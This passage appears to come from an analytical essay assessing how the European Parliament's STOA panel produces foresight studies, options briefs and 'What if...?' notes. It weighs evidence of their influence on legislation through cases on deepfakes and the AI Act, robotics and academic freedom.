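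The scenarios are set in 2050, so they also can't be fully checked until long after the five-year term of the MEPs who receive the study. Parts of them can go out of date much sooner. Two of the four assume that the EU will not use new breeding techniques, but by June 2026 STOA was holding a workshop on how to implement the EU's new rules for these techniques. If farmers take up the new varieties, those two scenarios will be obsolete more than 20 years before 2050.

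Van Woensel (2024) would not count this as a failure, arguing in *Foresight in EU policy‐making* that foresight helps policymakers take decisions that remain adaptable when events are unpredictable. On this view, the right test is whether the study left MEPs better prepared for the new techniques than they would otherwise have been. That standard is reasonable but harder to apply than checking a forecast, since nobody can observe how prepared MEPs would have been without the study.

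Scenarios would be easier to check if they were set in the nearer future. The European Commission's health department commissioned its own foresight study on pesticides, published by RAND, which covers 2030 and beyond and ties its scenarios to reduction targets for 2030.

Van Woensel and Vrščaj promised at the start that a thorough assessment of the first pilot projects would guide later use of the method. Amuso and Van Woensel's article covers the whole decade, but it focuses more on choosing stakeholders than on results, and one of its two authors designed the method.

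### Options briefs

Few MEPs have time to read a 91-page appendix, so STOA publishes options briefs, short documents that set out the policy options of a longer study. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *The future of crop protection in Europe* (2021) is a four-page example. It opens with an introduction and a diagram that places crop protection within the farm, the supply chain and international trade. It then describes seven options, from keeping the present law to restricting chemical pesticides, and the likely consequences of each.

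The brief credits the underlying study to eight Wageningen researchers and lists Van Woensel as the official responsible, but it does not say who wrote the brief itself. Wageningen's catalogue entry for *The future of crop protection in Europe* credits it to Bremmer, Riemens and Reinders, so the researchers seem to have condensed their own work in this case.

The brief leaves out the scenarios, the workshop and the list of references, so an MEP who reads only the brief would not learn that this was a foresight study. It also omits most of the main report's discussion of what each option would mean for farmers, consumers, industry and NGOs.

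These cuts matter most for the option of loosening the rules on new breeding techniques, which was politically the most sensitive:

- The main report quotes the Commission's scientific advisers, who wanted to revise the EU's directive on genetically modified organisms (GMOs) as part of "a broad dialogue" with stakeholders and the public. The brief keeps the call for revision and drops the dialogue.
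- In the main report, "it is argued that" some techniques should be exempt from GMO law. In the brief, they simply "should be exempt".
- The main report warns that consumers may reject the new varieties as unnatural and that some NGOs would be disappointed. The brief mentions neither.

All three changes make the option look less contested than it does in the study. This was probably a side effect of cutting for length, since qualifications are the easiest words to remove. The brief does keep some drawbacks of other options, for example that diversified cropping can reduce farmers' income and that a ban on chemical pesticides would lower yields and so require more farmland.

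Briefs also differ in how much choice they offer. STOA's 2021 study on the liability of online platforms, which has its own brief, presents six options in order of increasing intervention, and an MEP of almost any party could find one to support. The options in the brief for *Digital automation and the future of work* (January 2021) are closer to a single programme. They go beyond skills and training to a "digital social contract" based on industrial democracy and social partnership, so an MEP who opposes a larger role for trade unions would find less to use.

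### "What if...?" notes

A "What if...?" note comes at the start of the process, before anyone has commissioned a study on the subject or drafted a law. It introduces a technological trend and its possible consequences, and is meant to raise awareness and provoke thought. STOA published ten in 2021, about half as many as its full studies.

Officials in the unit can write these notes themselves, without a tender or a contractor, which makes the notes a cheap way to find out whether a subject interests MEPs. Van Woensel, for example, wrote one in 2019 with Jens Van Steerteghem on what would happen if we no longer needed cows for our beef.

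The question in the title serves partly as a scenario, because the reader has to accept a change and think about what would follow. But a note covers only one imagined change, while a foresight study covers several competing futures, and whoever picks the question also decides which change to take seriously. Some of the questions are not about inventions. "What if we chose new metaphors for artificial intelligence?" (2021) is about how people talk about a technology that already exists.

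It is unclear how regularly STOA still produces either format. ERA Portal Austria's count of the 2024 publications has no separate line for "What if...?" notes. It also might not show options briefs separately, since STOA published the one on crop protection as an annex to the study.

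## How far do STOA studies shape legislation?

Influence on a law is hard to observe, because MEPs hear from lobbyists, officials, researchers and each other, and rarely record where an amendment came from. The evidence that a study had an effect can be of very different quality. From weakest to strongest, it might be that:

1. STOA published a study on the same subject as a bill.
2. A parliamentary text cites the study.
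3. One of the study's options reappears in the law.
4. Someone who drafted the law confirms that they used the study.
5. There are good grounds for thinking that the law would have been different without it.

Even fairly good evidence of influence is not conclusive. MEPs may cite a study out of courtesy, or to support a view they already held. An option from a study may reappear in legislation because the same experts also advised the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, or because it was obvious. The best evidence would be a draft that its author changed after reading the study, in a way nobody else was suggesting.

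### What STOA counts

STOA's annual report for 2021 lists the "relevant" committees and parliamentary files for each study. These lists show which bills a study might have informed, but some files were closed before the study came out. The entry for *Digital automation and the future of work*, published in January 2021, includes resolutions on AI ethics and on civil liability for AI that Parliament had adopted in October 2020. The lists can also leave out an obvious bill. The entry for *Liability of online platforms* includes the AI Act but not the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on what platforms must do about illegal content.

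According to the report, more than 3,800 people took part in STOA events in 2021, up from 2,500 the year before, and STOA's blog and website had more than 233,640 views, up from 120,000. The figures do not separate MEPs and their assistants from students, journalists or lobbyists, and page views do not show whether anyone used what they read.

A request from a committee is better evidence of demand. The security and defence subcommittee asked for two of the 2021 studies, on hybrid threats and on the battlefield of 2040, so at least some of its members presumably wanted the results. STOA makes the stronger claim that its work on AI and other disruptive technologies is "a substantial contribution to policy debates", which neither the file lists nor the audience figures can support.

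### Does the advice arrive in time?

An EU law usually starts with a Commission proposal. In Parliament, one or more rapporteurs write a draft report with amendments, other MEPs propose their own, and the committee votes, followed by the full Parliament. Parliament negotiates the final text with the Council of the EU, which represents the national governments. A study is probably most useful to MEPs between the proposal and the committee vote, when they are still deciding what to change.

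The 2021 report gives start and publication dates for several studies on digital technology and security:

| Study | Started | Published | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tackling deepfakes in European policy | November 2020 | July 2021 | 8 |
| Liability of online platforms | February 2020 | February 2021 | 12 |
| Innovative technologies shaping the 2040 battlefield | July 2020 | July 2021 | 12 |
| Online platforms: economic and societal effects | February 2020 | March 2021 | 13 |
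| Digital automation and the future of work | September 2019 | January 2021 | 16 |
| Strategic communications and hybrid threats | October 2019 | March 2021 | 17 |

The AI Act moved slowly enough that studies on some of these timetables could have informed Parliament's work. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, Parliament's rapporteurs published their draft report a year later, and the full Parliament adopted its amendments in June 2023. An eight-month study begun on the day of the proposal would have appeared four months before the draft report. A sixteen-month study would have missed the draft report by four months but still appeared in time for the later votes.

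Other laws pass much faster. The Commission proposed a package of changes to the AI Act on 19 November 2025, and Parliament and the Council adopted it less than eight months later, on 8 July 2026, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If STOA had waited for the proposal, even a study as quick as the one on deepfakes would have come too late. To be useful on a bill like this, STOA has to choose the subject before the Commission acts, or use a quicker format. In June 2021, for example, it invited its International Advisory Board, a group of 31 outside experts and public figures, to discuss the AI Act with Panel members two months after the Commission proposed it.

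### Deepfakes and the AI Act

The deepfakes study is a good test because it was well timed and suggested specific changes to the proposed AI Act. STOA started the study five months before the Commission proposed the Act and published it three months after. The Panel heard the results in October 2021, six months before the rapporteurs' draft.

For *Tackling deepfakes in European policy* (2021), van Huijstee, van Boheemen and colleagues reviewed published research and existing policy, interviewed nine experts and had experts review their policy options. They found that the Commission's proposal required people who used deepfake tools to label the results but did not classify the tools as high-risk. It was also unclear whether the proposal's prohibitions covered any deepfakes.

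The options brief, European Parliamentary Research Service's *Tackling deepfakes in European policy* (2021), has 30 options, ranging from media literacy to economic sanctions. With so many, a few would probably match almost any law on the subject. Six were about the AI Act's own rules, and five of these are specific enough to trace:

| Option in the study | Parliament's texts, 2022–2023 | EU law by December 2026 |
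|---|---|---|
| Make providers of deepfake tools build in labelling | Labelling duty stays with users | Providers must mark output in machine-readable form |
| Treat deepfake tools as high-risk | In the 2022 draft, for deepfakes of real people | Not included |
| Specify what labels contain and how they look | Clear, visible label that names the maker where possible | Clear disclosure, but no duty to name the maker |
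| Narrow the exceptions to labelling | Some narrower, some wider | Narrower than the Commission proposed |
| Ban certain uses | No ban in the deepfake clause | Ban on tools for making sexual deepfakes without consent |

Four of the study's five options are at least partly in the law today, but the route each one took makes it less clear how much the study influenced the outcome.

The high-risk option came closest to following the expected path. High-risk status would have obliged providers to assess risks, document their systems and arrange human oversight. In April 2022, the European Parliament's two rapporteurs for the bill, Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache, proposed this status for systems that make deceptive audio or video of real people. They cited the systems' "potential for deception", but their explanatory statement does not mention STOA, and neither was on the Panel. They also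 proposed high-risk status for AI systems that write news articles or novels that could pass for human work, which is not among the study's options. They may well have reached both proposals by their own reasoning. The final Act leaves deepfakes out of the high-risk list and relies on a transparency rule, which *What constitutes a Deep Fake?* (2024) examines.

Negotiators probably took up the option of making providers responsible after Parliament had settled its own position. In the amendments that Parliament adopted in June 2023, the duty to label deepfakes still fell on users, whereas the final Act kept a duty for users and added one for providers. If the study did influence this change, it was not through the amendments of the MEPs it was written for. A simpler explanation is that negotiators were responding to the spread of generative AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and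 by the time of the deal in December 2023, millions of people were using tools that generate text and images. Negotiators hardly needed a study from 2021 to conclude that the makers of these tools should have some responsibility.

The closest match is in the definition of deepfakes. Van Huijstee and colleagues define them as "manipulated or synthetic audio or visual media that seem authentic" and that feature people who appear to say or do things they never said or did. KEI's *New EU AI legislation* shows that Parliament's committees wrote of "manipulated or synthetic audio, image or video content" that would falsely appear authentic and that depicts people in a similar way. The Commission's version also covered objects, places and events, so Parliament narrowed the definition to people, as the study had done, and used some of the same words. Parliament may have drawn on the study, although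 both texts could have drawn on an earlier definition. The narrower version did not last, as the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu again includes objects, places, entities and events.

Parliament's amendments also went against the study's warning that a generous reading of the exceptions could leave many deepfakes unlabelled. Parliament required a short notice on satire, films and other creative works, but it kept the broad exception for freedom of expression. It also extended another exception, which had covered only uses authorised by law to fight crime, to any use authorised by law. The final Act dropped the general exception for free expression and again limited the other to fighting crime.

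The ban took the longest. The 2021 study suggested that labels might not be enough for non-consensual pornography or political disinformation, and that lawmakers could prohibit certain applications. The AI Act of 2024 did not ban sexual deepfakes. In June 2026, Parliament voted by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, for changes that did (European Parliament, *AI Act*). Providers may no longer sell systems that create intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless the systems have adequate safeguards to prevent this. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). It does not cover political deepfakes, for which the study had raised the possibility of a complete moratorium.

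The European Parliament had pushed for this ban, according to Michael McNamara, one of its two rapporteurs for the changes. He said nudification apps humiliate real people, "overwhelmingly women". Van Huijstee and colleagues had also found that pornographic deepfakes almost exclusively target women. But by 2026 McNamara could have learned this from many victims and news reports, and his statement does not mention the study.

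The same package delayed the providers' duty until 2 December for systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026, while newer ones had to comply from August, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). The study's suggestion about providers therefore took more than five years to take effect as an obligation, and anyone assessing the study's effect in 2022 or 2023 would have reached a quite different result.

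### Robots: a citation and help with drafting

STOA's role is much easier to document in Parliament's February 2017 resolution on robots, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, which cites STOA's 2016 study on the ethical aspects of cyber-physical systems. Cyber-physical systems are machines, such as robots and self-driving cars, that link software to the physical world. The study was one of STOA's first foresight projects.

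The resolution also has a Charter on Robotics as an annex, which Parliament says the Scientific Foresight Unit helped to draw up. The charter contains a code of conduct for robotics engineers, a code for research ethics committees, and model licences for designers and users. The unit's involvement is better evidence of influence than a citation, because its officials worked on the text that MEPs adopted. This influence differs from that of a published study, since officials could answer questions and suggest wording, and an MEP could have benefited from their help without reading the study.

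In the resolution, which was not a law, MEPs asked the Commission to propose a directive on civil liability for robots. They wanted common EU definitions, a register of advanced robots where necessary, and a "black box" in such robots to record their actions. They also asked the Commission to consider a European agency for robotics and AI. Parltrack, a website that follows Parliament's files, marks the procedure as completed, but this only means that Parliament finished its work on the resolution.

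The request for a liability law met some resistance. The Parliament Magazine's *Civil law rules on robotics* reports one objection, that EU rules on machinery, product safety and civil aviation already applied to robots. The Commission did not propose a directive on robots. In 2022 it proposed one on liability for AI more generally, but withdrew it in 2025. The EU has no robotics agency either, although the Commission set up an AI Office in 2024. The AI Act shares some of the resolution's aims, such as human oversight and keeping records of what a system does. But it came seven years later, after much other work on AI ethics, so these provisions are hard to attribute to the charter.

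STOA clearly influenced what Parliament asked for in this case. It had much less visible effect on what the EU then did.

### Academic freedom: the chair as rapporteur

STOA's work on academic freedom also led up to a request for a law. STOA launched a forum in 2022, and the forum's first studies, published in 2023, covered the state of academic freedom in EU countries and ways of monitoring it. This work became the Academic Freedom Monitor, a series of studies that tracks the situation over time. On 17 January 2024, Parliament adopted a resolution asking the Commission to propose a law protecting the freedom of scientific research.

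The rapporteur for the resolution was Christian Ehler, who also chaired STOA. This was allowed and quite natural, since Ehler had worked on research policy for years. An MEP who has helped to commission a study is also more likely to read it than one who receives it by email. But Ehler's two roles make the effect of the studies very hard to isolate. The order of events would be the same whether the studies convinced Ehler and his colleagues that a law was necessary, or Ehler already wanted a law and saw the studies and the resolution as two ways to get one.

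A better test would be whether the studies changed the content of the request. For example, if Ehler had first wanted only a general declaration and added a specific protection after the researchers found a gap in national laws, the studies would deserve some of the credit. The dates alone can't show whether this happened, but his drafts and notes might.

In May 2025 Commission President Ursula von der Leyen promised to write the freedom of scientific research into EU law through a European Research Area Act, which the Commission planned to propose in 2026. Parliament had asked for this, at least in outline, in a resolution the year before. However, von der Leyen made the promise at an event meant to attract researchers to Europe, while the US government was cutting research funding and pressuring universities. That gave the Commission a strong reason of its own to act, and probably a more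 urgent one than Parliament's resolution.

### Are amendments the right test?

Many people who work in technology assessment would object to judging STOA by what ends up in a law. In the early 2000s, technology assessment institutes in a European project called TAMI compared their methods and described the kinds of impact their work could have. They defined impact broadly, as a change in what the people involved in a debate know, think or do. By this definition, a study has an impact if it helps an MEP understand a technology better or see that a dispute is really about values, even if no amendment follows.

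TAMI produced a framework for describing impact but did not measure how often parliamentary studies achieve it. The people who developed the framework also had an interest in how impact was defined. Miltos Ladikas, who co-edited the project's book, now coordinates ITAS's work for STOA. The definition may still be right, but it suits the institutes, because a claim that a study changed knowledge or attitudes is much harder to disprove than a claim about an amendment.

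There are good reasons to take the broader view seriously. The STOA Rules commit the Panel to long-term goals, and a study of farming in 2050 should not have to produce an amendment within a year. Some of the most valuable effects would also not be visible in the text of a law, such as when a study persuades an MEP to drop a bad amendment before anyone else sees it. The people affected by a bill also appear to think that the studies matter. The pharmaceutical industry's lobby group sent comments on the 2023 study of drug development, which it would have had little reason to do if it expected MEPs to ignore the result.

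But the studies' usefulness to lawmakers still has to be shown, even if the effects are long-term. If STOA improves debates, some MEPs should be able to name a study that changed their mind or helped them understand a bill. The three cases here are among the studies most likely to show an effect, since each was followed by a parliamentary text on the same subject. Even so, the best evidence is a citation and some help with a charter, and the evidence for a typical STOA study is probably weaker.

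It seems fair to judge different studies by different standards. The deepfakes study proposed changes to particular parts of a bill that MEPs were about to amend, so it is reasonable to ask whether any MEP used them. The foresight studies need a slower test, such as interviews with members some years later.

STOA could collect some of this evidence cheaply. Its annual reports already match each study with bills and committees, so it knows which rapporteurs and advisers to ask. It would learn more about a study's effect from a short interview soon after the committee vote, while people still remember what they read, than from another year of page views. The interviewer should preferably come from outside STOA, since MEPs may be reluctant to tell the Secretariat that nobody read its study.
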